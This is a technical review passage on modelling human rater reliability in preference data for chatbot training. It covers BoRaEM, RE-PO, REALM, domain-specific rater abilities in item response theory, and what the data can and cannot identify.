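Fitting the Boltzmann-rational model is awkward because it multiplies two sets of unknowns, the abilities and the rewards. Either set would be easy to estimate if we knew the other. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an algorithm called BoRaEM, which is a form of expectation–maximization, like the method of Dawid and Skene. BoRaEM replaces the logarithm of the logistic curve with a parabola that touches it at the current estimate, because the maximum of a parabola has a simple formula.

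Starting from provisional values, such as an ability of 0.8 for every rater, the algorithm works as follows:

1. **Estimation step.** For each comparison, multiply the rater's current ability by the reward of the picked response minus that of the rejected one. Call the result z, and compute κ = tanh(z/2)/(2z), or κ = 1/4 if z = 0. This number sets how sharply the parabola bends.
2. **Update the abilities.** For each rater, let d be the reward of the picked response minus that of the rejected one in each comparison. The new ability is β = Σd / (2Σκd²), where the sums run over that rater's comparisons.
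3. **Update the rewards.** Hold the abilities fixed, solve a system of linear equations, Hr = b, for all the rewards at once, and shift the rewards so that they average zero.
4. **Repeat.** Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, put the rewards back on a standard scale, and return to step 1. Stop when the fit no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose a rater named Uma has an estimated ability of 1. In three comparisons, she picked responses that were 2 points better, 1 point better and 1 point worse than the alternative, so d is 2, 1 and −1. The corresponding values of κ are 0.19, 0.23 and 0.23. The sum of d is 2 and the sum of κd² is 1.22. Her one mistake lowers her estimated ability from 1 to 2/(2 × 1.22) = 0.82.

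The software also adds a penalty that pulls abilities toward zero. Under the default setting, this in effect adds 1 to Σκd², which lowers Uma's ability to 0.45. If she had made 30 comparisons in the same proportions, it would be 0.76. Raters who have made few comparisons therefore look like guessers until further comparisons show otherwise.

In the reward update, b has one entry for each response, equal to half the total ability of the raters who picked it minus half the total ability of those who rejected it. The matrix H records which responses were compared, with each comparison weighted by κβ². Solving for a single response's reward gives a weighted average over its comparisons, where each win contributes the opponent's reward plus 1/(2κβ) and each loss contributes the opponent's reward minus 1/(2κβ).

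With κ at 0.25, a win from a rater with β = 1 suggests a lead of 2 points and has a weight of 0.25. A win from a rater with β = 0.5 suggests a lead of 4 points, because a weaker rater needs a larger gap to notice a difference, but it has a weight of only 0.06. A rater with β = 0 has no influence, and a win from a rater with negative β counts as a loss.

No round of the algorithm makes the fit worse, but the final result may not be the best possible one. Reversing the signs of all rewards and all abilities, for instance, fits the data equally well. Shejole and colleagues prove that each update comes close to the best available, but their theorem assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Two rewards can then differ by at most 0.2, and even a rater with β = 1 would pick the better item only 55% of the time at that gap, so the theorem covers only data in which every comparison is close.

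### Results with and without unreliable raters

Shejole and colleagues tested the algorithm on two datasets with independent answer keys. In the first, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, choosing the older of two faces, and the key was each person's real age. In the second, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of 472 texts, choosing which of two was harder to read, and the key was a standard reading level. The table gives the share of pairs that each method's fitted rewards put in the correct order. HBTL, a 2020 method, uses gradient descent to fit the same formula as BoRaEM.

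| Method | Face age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

By modeling the raters, BoRaEM improved on plain Bradley–Terry by only 0.2 percentage points on the face data. It improved by 1.55 points on the text data, but Crowd-BT did better still. BoRaEM's main advantage over HBTL is speed. It took under 7 seconds on the face data, while HBTL took 83.

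Screening is probably a large part of why the gain on faces was small. The face dataset already excluded raters who failed gold items with large age differences. If the remaining raters have similar abilities, the Boltzmann-rational model gives them similar weights and orders the items much as plain Bradley–Terry does. The number of comparisons per item is a less likely explanation, because each face appeared in about 55 comparisons and each text in about 50. Still, the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of screening.

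Aczel and colleagues offer a closer test, in which raters judged images from 28 compression systems. Only some of the raters had passed checks of their eyesight and display. The researchers repeatedly resampled the raters and counted how often each method agreed with a compression contest's official leaderboard on the top system. With screened raters, BBQ agreed in 99.9% of samples and a Bradley–Terry model that doesn't include rater quality agreed in 98.9%. With unscreened raters, the figures were 61.4% and 23.6%.

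The benefit was much smaller for the ranking as a whole. With unscreened raters, the rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for the simpler model. Crowd-BT had trouble with the full pool, probably because the crowdworkers had made fewer than 40 comparisons each, too few for it to estimate their quality well. (Two of the three researchers worked for the company that funded this data collection, which sells rater-quality evaluation.)

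Shejole and colleagues also added artificial spammers to the face data, who made up as much as 44% of the enlarged pool. Some picked at random, some always favored one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. BoRaEM and HBTL lost the least accuracy, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate.

Suppose honest raters pick the better item 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between the items. If 44% of the pool guesses, the pool's overall accuracy drops to 63% and the apparent gap to 0.53. If that 44% instead reverses every judgment, accuracy drops to 53% and the apparent gap to 0.11, so chance can easily put items in the wrong order. A model that detects the raters who reverse their judgments can give them negative abilities and recover information from their answers.

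These tests favor models of rater ability because the errors of artificial spammers are easy to detect. The spammers either err independently of one another or give the exact opposite of the correct answer. Han and colleagues note that deliberate sabotage is less common in crowdsourcing than random answering. Honest raters who are all misled by the same cue would be a harder test.

### One reliability per rater on MultiPref

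The same face or text recurs in many comparisons, but a chatbot's response usually appears in only a few, so its reward has to come from a language model trained on other responses. Two research groups have combined such training with estimates of rater reliability on MultiPref, the dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, used the Crowd-BT formula. They mainly combined it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats a response's reward as the degree to which training has made the response more probable. RE-PO asks how likely each label is to be correct. If the chatbot being trained gives the rater's pick a probability p, and the rater's reliability is η, the answer is

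w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Plain DPO pushes p toward 1, whereas RE-PO pushes it toward w. Suppose the chatbot assigns a pick a probability of p = 0.1. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.5 and the label still raises p, but with less than half the force of plain DPO. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.14, which is so close to p that the label has almost no effect. A rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels. In practice, the researchers started every rater at 0.9 and updated a running average during training.

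RE-PO gives each rater in the MultiPref dataset a separate reliability. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers, training with RE-PO instead of plain DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. These win rates are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The gains were similar with a different AI judge. Most raters' reliabilities ended near 1, but some ended much lower regardless of the starting value.

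It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from distinguishing between raters. Cao and colleagues used data without rater identities in their main experiments and estimated one reliability for the entire dataset. RE-PO still raised DPO's adjusted win rate by 7.0 points for Mistral-7B and 3.3 points for Llama-3-8B, about as much as on MultiPref. Much of the improvement may therefore come from discounting labels to which the chatbot assigns a low probability, regardless of who supplied them.

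The estimates are also partly circular, because the chatbot serves as the answer key. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers true reliabilities if the chatbot's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. The estimates also closely tracked the true values in a test with random noise they added, but that noise was unrelated to the content of the responses. An expert who regularly catches errors the chatbot misses would disagree with it for good reasons and still receive a low reliability.

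Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, instead inferred the correct answers from the raters' own judgments. They fitted the Dawid–Skene model to MultiPref's helpfulness judgments with three categories (A is better, B is better, or a tie). A rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three categories. Mean reliability was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A tail of raters scored below 0.4, which the researchers traced mainly to people who had labeled very few comparisons.

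The way they calculate reliability makes such a tail likely. If a rater has judged only one comparison that the model classifies as a tie, their accuracy on ties is either 0 or 1, so that one label moves their reliability by a third. A low score in this tail is a sign of too little data rather than incompetence.

Even with plenty of data, the score reflects a rater's habits as well as their competence. A rater who always identifies the better response but never declares a tie has accuracies of 1, 1 and 0, for a reliability of 0.67, barely above the average. Guessing gives 0.33. The Dawid–Skene model also has no term for difficulty, so it's hard to see how it could fully correct for ambiguous comparisons, though Huang and colleagues argue that their estimates don't penalize people who happened to receive them.

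These definitions help explain why most raters score near 1 in one study and around 0.65 in the other. In the Crowd-BT formula, a perfectly reliable rater still picks the worse response fairly often when the two responses are close in quality, and such picks hardly lower η. The Dawid–Skene model, by contrast, counts every label that differs from the inferred category as an error. RE-PO's high starting values also help keep its estimates high.

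Huang and colleagues then used the inferred answers for training. They dropped the comparisons that the model classified as ties, which were 29% of the total, compared with 12% when every rater's vote counted equally. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed, but the weights varied only modestly, from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for unanimity.

With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's adjusted win rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, but its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. With SimPO, another training method, its adjusted win rate rose more, from 73.1% to 80.1%.

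The evidence that the raters' reliabilities mattered is better here. Removing the reliability estimates but keeping the weighting by agreement gave Llama-3-8B an adjusted win rate of 35.8%, almost the same as with plain DPO. Keeping the estimates but removing the weighting gave 37.5%. Dropping the comparisons that raters said they were least confident about gave only 36.1%. But AI judges decided all these win rates, and in Jha's analysis of MultiPref such judges sided with crowdworkers more often than with experts. A higher win rate therefore doesn't show that the method gave more weight to the raters who knew the subject.

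Both studies also used a single number for each rater across all subjects. In *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan list the inability to model interaction effects among the shortcomings of earlier methods. Such an effect occurs when, for example, a rater is better than others on some items and worse on the rest. Suppose a rater has a β of 2 on coding and 0 on medicine, and judges equal numbers of comparisons from each, all with a gap of 1. They are right 88% of the time on coding and 50% on medicine, or 69% overall, which corresponds to a single β of 0.8. A model using that single β would give too little weight to their judgments of code and treat their guesses about medicine as evidence.

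## Models with a separate ability for each domain

Suppose rater A picks the better response 90% of the time on medicine and 60% of the time on law, while rater B is right 60% of the time on medicine and 90% on law. If both judge equal numbers of comparisons from each subject, a model with one ability per rater puts them both at 75%. When they disagree about two medical answers, the model gives their judgments equal weight.

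A model with separate abilities takes into account how accurate each person is in the domain being judged. Suppose A is right with probability 0.9 in that domain and B with probability 0.6. A picks the first response, B picks the second, and each response is equally likely beforehand to be better. If the first is better, the probability of these picks is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, because A is right and B is wrong. If the second is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86.

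A and B would disagree on 42% of medical comparisons. Settling these disagreements by coin flip gives an answer key that is 75% correct on medicine, while always siding with A gives one that is 90% correct. The gain depends on A being better at one subject and B at the other. If A scored 90% on medicine and 70% on law, and B scored 80% and 60%, a single score would already favor A on both subjects. Separate abilities would then change only the confidence in A's picks.

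### Several abilities in one formula

Item response theory handles several abilities by replacing the single number θ with a list:

P(correct) = σ(a·θ − b).

Here θ holds one ability per domain, and a holds the item's loadings, which are its weights on each ability. The dot product a·θ multiplies each loading by the matching ability and adds the results. With medicine first and law second, A's abilities are (2.2, 0.4) and B's are (0.4, 2.2). For a purely medical comparison with loadings (1, 0) and a difficulty of 0, A's probability is σ(2.2) = 0.90 and B's is σ(0.4) = 0.60. A comparison of the same difficulty about a hospital's liability for a drug error might have loadings (0.5, 0.5), which would give both raters a probability of σ(1.3) = 0.79.

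As with the Rasch model, subtracting a difficulty works poorly for comparisons unless the analyst adds a guessing floor of 0.5. The analyst can instead set b to 0 and let all the loadings shrink as the reward gap shrinks. For example, with loadings of (0.1, 0), A is right 55% of the time and B 51%.

The dot product also makes the model compensatory, meaning that a high ability in one domain makes up for a low one in another. Take a specialist with abilities of (4, −2) and a generalist with (1, 1), judging a comparison that has loadings of (1, 1) and a difficulty of 0. Both sums are 2, so with a floor of 0.5 both raters have a 94% chance of being right. A noncompensatory model multiplies the chances of success on each skill instead:

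P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 σ(θ₁ − b₁) σ(θ₂ − b₂).

With both difficulties at 0, the specialist's chance falls to 56% and the generalist's to 77%.

Which version fits depends on what is wrong with the worse response. If it contains a medical error and a separate legal error, a rater who spots either one can reject it, so either skill is enough. If the legal conclusion is wrong only because of a subtle medical fact, a rater needs both skills to see the error. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2015) uses the stricter version to assemble groups of crowdworkers. Each task has a minimum level of knowledge in every domain, such as English comprehension, English editing and French translation, and a surplus in one domain doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. The rater models below either use the dot product or assign each item to a single domain, in which case the choice between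 versions doesn't matter.

### What makes a good domain

Developers can fix the domains in advance by tagging each comparison as medicine, law or code and setting its loadings on the other domains to 0. Each ability then has a plain meaning, but the tags may not match how raters' competence differs. Developers can instead infer the loadings from the answers, by finding which raters tend to succeed on the same comparisons. This can reveal unexpected divisions, but the resulting dimensions have no names, and an analyst can rotate them without changing the model's predictions, so somebody has to decide what they mean.

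Domains are useful when raters' order of ability stays roughly the same within each domain but changes from one domain to another. Subject is the obvious choice of domain, but a subject such as medicine can be too broad, since a cardiologist may know little about skin disease. Narrower domains, however, leave fewer labels for estimating each ability.

Subject may also be the wrong way to divide abilities into domains. A rater who habitually looks things up could catch a wrong dose, a misquoted statute and a false date without training in medicine, law or history. For comparisons that depend on such errors, fact-checking would be a better domain than any of the three subjects. Two explanations of a diagnosis to a frightened patient may differ mainly in tact, even though the subject is medicine. Domains could also be defined by task type, such as summarizing or debugging.

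Developers can usually identify a comparison's subject and task type from the prompt and choose a rater accordingly. Fact-checking is harder to use this way, because whether a comparison tests it depends on whether one of the responses contains a factual error, and developers often need the rater to find that out.

*Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) supports dividing by skill. It treats a linguistic labeling task as 14 skills, one for each feature that people had to label. People could apply some skills on the first attempt, while others became stable only after a second, focused round or remained unstable. This shows that the skills differ in difficulty, but a skill that is hard for everyone needs only a higher difficulty parameter. Separate abilities are worth adding when people differ in which skills they are better at.

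Models can also treat a person's abilities in different domains as separate but related. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024), a survey, lists skill ontologies, which describe how skills relate to one another, alongside single-skill and multi-skill models. *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) assumes that people's performance in different domains follows a multivariate normal distribution, which includes the correlation between each pair of domains. Performance in familiar domains then helps predict performance in a new one.

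Suppose average accuracy is 70% in both medicine and biology, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each and a correlation of 0.6. For a rater known to score 90% in medicine, 20 points above average, the model predicts 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82% in biology, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A single ability would be enough for both domains if the correlation were 1, while accuracy in medicine would not help predict accuracy in biology if it were 0. Estimating the correlation requires raters who have worked in both domains. The model also has to allow for learning, since raters' knowledge of a new domain can change as they work.

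### Early models from crowdsourcing

Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, modeled people who answered yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a photograph shows a duck. Each image has a list of features x, and each rater has a list of weights w and a threshold τ. The chance that the rater says yes is

P(yes) = Φ(w·x − τ),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ. The relative sizes of the weights indicate which features the rater relies on, and their overall size indicates how consistently. A high threshold means the rater is slow to say yes. The model estimates features, weights and thresholds from the answers alone, without access to the images.

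In one experiment, raters sorted 200 pictures of invented creatures called greebles into two kinds, with 20 raters for each picture. The researchers told some raters that the kinds differed in height and others that they differed in color. Both clues were informative. The model found two dimensions, roughly height and color, and two groups of raters that matched the instructions. A few raters misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and answered backwards, so the model gave them weights with the opposite sign.

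The experiment shows that yes-or-no answers can reveal different kinds of rater. But these raters differed in the criterion they had been given, which is closer to a difference in taste than in competence.

A second experiment used 240 photographs, of which 200 showed mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese or red-necked grebes and 40 showed no clearly visible bird. For each photograph, 40 raters said whether they could see a duck. In the fitted model, the raters seemed to fall into at least three groups: those who counted only ducks, those who counted ducks and grebes, and those who counted ducks, grebes and geese. The model's labels were correct for 75.4% of the photographs, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD, which multiplies one ability by one easiness.

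The extra dimensions don't account for all of the 15-point lead over GLAD. GLAD also lacks a threshold for each rater, and Welinder and colleagues found in simulations that it does worse than a majority vote when thresholds vary widely. A fairer test of the extra dimensions would compare their model with a one-dimensional version that kept the thresholds. Their simulations also showed that estimating two dimensions takes more data than estimating one.

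Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan extended GLAD itself. As Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, explain, they turned ability and easiness into lists and replaced the product with a dot product:

P(correct) = σ(α·e).

If the numbers in e can be negative, the formula can represent the tidy program with a hidden bug, which ordinary GLAD cannot. Suppose the first dimension is skill at finding bugs, the second is how much presentation sways the rater, and the comparison has e = (1, −1). An expert with scores (3.2, 0.3) is right σ(2.9) = 95% of the time, while a lay rater with scores (0.2, 1.05) is right σ(−0.85) = 30% of the time. The second dimension is hardly an ability, though, and a rater may score high on it because of a considered preference for readable code.

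The extended model also uses side information, such as raters' demographics and features of the items, to set its initial estimates. In preference collection, a medical degree could raise a new rater's estimated ability in medicine before they had judged anything. The estimate would then move toward the rater's own record as they labeled more items.

Other models in the survey choose domains differently. One estimates the number of dimensions from the data. Another is designed for questions that come with a text and uses latent Dirichlet allocation, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together. This model gives each rater a separate expertise on each topic but each question a single difficulty. The topics are easy to interpret from their vocabulary, but questions with similar vocabulary may require different skills. For example, a question about a drug's dose and one about its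 price would probably share a topic.

Jin and colleagues also describe a model meant to separate raters' expertise from their preferences. Each rater has their own correct answer to each question, which depends on how the question's features match the rater's preferences. The chance that they give that answer depends on their expertise minus the question's difficulty. If preferences could take any form, they could account for every disagreement, leaving nothing for expertise to explain, so the model ties each rater's preferences to a small set of topics. How much disagreement the model attributes to preferences depends partly on how strict this limit is.

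### Reliability that depends on the comparison

Domains don't need sharp borders. Yan (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, presented a model in which a rater's accuracy varies with the data they see. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought this idea to RLHF by making the β of the Boltzmann-rational model a function of the comparison:

P(A over B) = σ(β(A, B) × (r_A − r_B)).

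They tested it on two simulated robot tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. A and B were short stretches of behavior, compared by four synthetic raters. Each rater's β was 1 at the center of their specialty and fell off along a bell curve. For each comparison, the training algorithm chose either a random rater or the one with the highest β.

The researchers also varied how the algorithm chose comparisons. One method favored comparisons on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. Another favored pairs of similar behaviors, because a pair drawn from two different specialties may fall outside everyone's competence. A hybrid method combined the two. The table gives the mean final reward and standard deviation over five runs.

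| Rater | Choice of comparisons | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

For walking, choosing the most expert rater more than tripled the reward, and the gain was large compared with the variation between runs. The evidence from pole balancing is weaker because results varied too much for five runs to rule out chance. Pairs that span two specialties are probably less of a problem for chatbots, since both responses answer the same prompt.

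However, the researchers gave the algorithm each rater's true β for every comparison. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of knowing which raters are competent in which domains, but doesn't test whether an algorithm can infer this from their choices. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts suggested such inference would be hard. They propose looking at how much a rater's answers vary across similar comparisons, or training a neural network to predict expertise alongside the reward model. Freedman later worked with Svegliato, Wray and Russell on a framework in which raters differ in rationality, expertise and cost, and the algorithm has to decide whom to ask.

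### REALM with one expertise value per rater

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do infer expertise from the labels. Their method fine-tunes a language model on questions with a fixed set of K possible answers, without knowing which answers are correct. If the language model gives answer y to question Q a probability of p(y | Q), the chance that rater i gives that answer is

P(y | Q, i) = β_i p(y | Q) + (1 − β_i)/K.

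A rater with β = 1 answers as the language model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses. With two options, this has the same form as BBQ. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the language model and all the β values together, making the observed labels as probable as possible.

Each label affects the language model in proportion to the probability that it wasn't a guess:

w = β p / (β p + (1 − β)/K).

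Suppose there are four options and the language model gives a rater's answer a probability of 0.4. If the rater's β is 0.9, then w is 0.94 and the label has nearly its full effect, whereas a β of 0.1 gives a w of only 0.15. The method works even when each question has only one label, because the language model connects questions that different people answered.

The researchers tested this version on four datasets with real crowd labels. Raters judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and which emotion a Reddit comment expressed. The table gives test accuracy for a language model with 250 million parameters. Ordinary training uses the same labels but ignores who supplied them. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene first combine the labels for each item into one, so they need several labels per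 item.

| Dataset | One label per item: ordinary | One label per item: REALM | All labels: ordinary | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxicity | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
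| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

REALM was the most accurate method on the first three datasets and also with a larger language model. It made almost no difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality. That makes sense if its gains come from telling good raters from bad ones.

The size of the gains depends partly on how the researchers chose the raters. They kept only those who agreed most and least with the gold labels. For personal attacks, these were the top 150 and bottom 150 of 4,048 raters. An ordinary pool would have many more raters in the middle, so telling raters apart would probably help less.

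Ghiasvand and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew each rater's accuracy. On four datasets with three or more options, REALM gave raters who were right 90% of the time a β between 0.81 and 0.99. On a dataset with only two options, it gave those raters a β between 0.28 and 0.44, although it still ranked them above the others. They explain that guesses are harder to distinguish from informed answers when there are only two options. A preference comparison also has two options, so β might be useful for ranking raters in preference data but not for estimating their accuracy.

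The largest gain in the simulations, 50 percentage points, also came from that dataset. Two of the three raters there were right only 10% of the time. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so these raters were much worse than random, though the researchers call them near-random. Ordinary training used their mostly reversed labels and ended at 26% accuracy, while REALM ignored them and reached 76%. Raters who merely lack competence would do less damage, so REALM's gain would be smaller.

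REALM probably succeeded despite this bad majority because the language model already had some knowledge of the answers. In a similar test where all three raters labeled every question, Dawid–Skene, which uses only the labels, reached 35% and REALM reached 65%. The language model would help less in a domain it has little knowledge of, which is where developers most need to know which raters to trust.

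### REALM with a separate expertise value for each task

To allow for specialties, REALM replaces each rater's β with a row of values, one per task. The rows form a matrix of raters by tasks, and the formula uses the entry for the given rater and task. The domains are fixed because each question comes from a known dataset.

The researchers tested this version with three simulated raters, in three patterns of expertise, on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC, OpenBookQA and RiddleSense. The table gives accuracy over all three tasks for the largest language model (780 million parameters) when raters' errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers. Training on the correct answers gave 64.8%.

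| Chance that each rater is right | Ordinary training | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on one task, 10% on the other two | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| 90% on two tasks, 10% on the third | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| 90%, 50% and 10% on the three tasks | 59.1% | 62.3% |

REALM did better than ordinary training in all 27 combinations of language model size, expertise pattern and type of error. The biggest gap, 11.75 points, came when each rater was good at only one task and errors clustered on one wrong answer.

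The simulation resembles the example of raters A and B. Within each pattern, all three raters have the same average accuracy, and each is strong where another is weak, so a single score should not distinguish them. But the researchers compared the matrix only with ordinary training, not with the single-score version of REALM. Even if every rater had the same β, REALM would still give less weight to labels that the language model assigned low probability. RE-PO improved chatbot training in much the same way without distinguishing between raters. Some of the gain in the table may therefore be unrelated to specialties.

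Ghiasvand and colleagues conclude from the improved accuracy that the method recovered each rater's specialties, but they report expertise estimates only for the single-score version. The simulated contrasts are also much larger than those between A and B. A rater who is right 10% of the time on questions with four or five options does worse than someone guessing, while A is still right 60% of the time in the weaker subject, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

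This part of REALM therefore has no test on real people, and no test on preferences. Every question had a correct answer, and every question came with a known task. A collection of chatbot prompts has no such tags unless somebody adds them, and a single prompt may belong to several domains. The researchers suggest replacing the matrix with a rule that computes expertise from a numerical representation of the prompt:

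β_i(Q) = σ(ω_i·φ(Q)).

Here φ(Q) is the representation, which the language model would learn, and ω_i describes the rater's skills. This would let expertise vary gradually from prompt to prompt, but the paper leaves it for future work.

### What is missing for preference data

Most work on preferences still gives each rater a single number. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boltzmann-rational formula and allows each rater's β to be negative. The method worked well on simulated robot tasks as long as reliable raters outnumbered those who reversed their judgments. But it assigns only one value to a rater who is reliable about some behaviors and wrong about others, and the paper leaves context-dependent trust for future work.

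According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues built a model in 2025 that learns a reward and a context-dependent expertise for each rater from preferences. The model has the same form as the one in "The Expertise Problem", except that the expertise function is estimated rather than given. It assumes that no rater does worse than chance, and the researchers use a trusted subset of the data to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

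A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits a model with several abilities per rater to real preference data and compares it with a single-score model on held-out labels. Researchers could make a first attempt with MultiPref by tagging its prompts by subject, fitting both models to the same portion of the labels, and testing which better predicts the rest. They could then repeat the analysis with the subject tags shuffled. If the shuffled tags helped as much as the real ones, the improvement would come from the model's extra flexibility rather than from raters' knowledge of particular subjects.

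Better predictions still wouldn't prove that the abilities measure competence. Suppose a rater prefers short answers about code and long ones about medicine. A model with separate abilities could predict the rater's choices better than a model with a single score, by assigning a high ability in whichever subject the rater's taste matched the answer key. Gold items in each subject would be a more direct test, because they could show whether raters with a high estimated ability in medicine are better at catching a wrong dose.

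## What the data can and cannot determine

More labels make estimates more precise, but no number of labels can answer some questions about raters. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. If two values differ but every possible set of picks is as probable under one value as under the other, no amount of such data can distinguish them, and the analyst has to add an assumption or collect another kind of data.

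### Shift, scale and sign

The Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged, so abilities have no natural zero.

Once items differ in discrimination, abilities have no natural unit either. A person of ability 1 has a σ(2 × (1 − 2)) = 12% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 2 and discrimination 2. If we double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations, the chance is still σ(1 × (2 − 4)) = 12%. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same ambiguity, since a rater with β = 2 who faces a reward gap of 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as a rater with β = 1 who faces a gap of 1.

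The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues describe in their review of item response theory, is to give each ability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across people. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the pool's average. If a company hires better raters, everyone else's ability score falls, even though they judge as well as before.

Analysts usually assume that abilities are normally distributed, but the distribution for a pool of experts and crowdworkers might have two peaks. In *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to fit distributions of many shapes. They point out that the data then cannot determine the location, scale and orientation of the abilities unless the analyst adds constraints.

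The sign is a more serious ambiguity, because an answer key inferred from the raters' own picks may be entirely reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) names one trusted rater, which settles the sign for everyone whose picks overlap with that rater's.

With several domains, the key for each one can be reversed independently. If every comparison belongs to medicine, law or code, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of keys fit the data equally well, and a trusted rater in medicine doesn't help determine which code key is right. An analyst could assume that abilities in different domains are positively correlated. This rules out combinations in which only some keys are reversed, because reversing only the medical key, for example, would turn a correlation of 0.6 between medical and legal ability into −0.6. Two combinations remain, one with every key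 right and one with every key reversed.

### Raters who share no comparisons

Linkage is the overlap in the items different raters label, which puts their estimates on one scale. Suppose two teams label separate batches and each gets 80% right. The teams may be equally able, or one may be more able and have had a harder batch. The labels can't be used to tell which, because adding 2 to every ability and difficulty for one team and its batch doesn't change any probability. They can still be used to rank raters within each team.

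Shared items would put the two teams on a common scale. If both teams also judged a set of equally hard gold items and scored 80% and 60% on them, their odds of success would be 4 and 1.5. Under the Rasch model, their abilities would then differ by ln 4 − ln 1.5 = 0.98. Raters who worked on both batches could also provide a link, as anchor items do when examiners compare groups.

Similarly, if doctors label only medicine and programmers label only code, no rater has labeled both, so their choices contain no information about how the two abilities are correlated.

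Feedback givers don't all have to judge every item. In *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2017) prove that a model with several abilities can recover people's chances of success on each item even when most responses are missing. The average error shrinks to zero as the numbers of people and items both grow. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the number of abilities and that every person is equally likely to answer every item. The second condition fails when a company sends medical prompts to doctors, though the researchers think they could relax it.

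### Rotation

Models with several abilities have a further ambiguity. Suppose Vera has an ability of 2 in medicine and 0 in law, and Will has 0 in medicine and 2 in law. We can replace these two dimensions with a general ability, (medicine + law)/2, and a contrast, (medicine − law)/2, and adjust the loadings so that the predictions stay the same.

| | Medicine, law | General, contrast |
|---|---|---|
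| Vera's abilities | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Will's abilities | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Loadings of a medical comparison | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Loadings of a legal comparison | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Loadings of a comparison about hospital liability | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

With all difficulties at 0, Vera's chance on the medical comparison is σ(2 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 88% in the first version and σ(1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 88% in the second. Every other probability also stays the same. In the second version, however, Vera and Will have equal general ability, and the liability comparison depends on one ability instead of two. Statisticians call this freedom to redefine the abilities "rotation", although the new axes may also be stretched or tilted toward each other.

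Rotation doesn't affect the choice of whom to ask, because both versions predict the same accuracy for every rater on every comparison. It matters when someone wants to call one of the numbers "medical ability". Chen, Li and Zhang prove that the chances of success can be recovered outright, but the loadings only up to a rotation.

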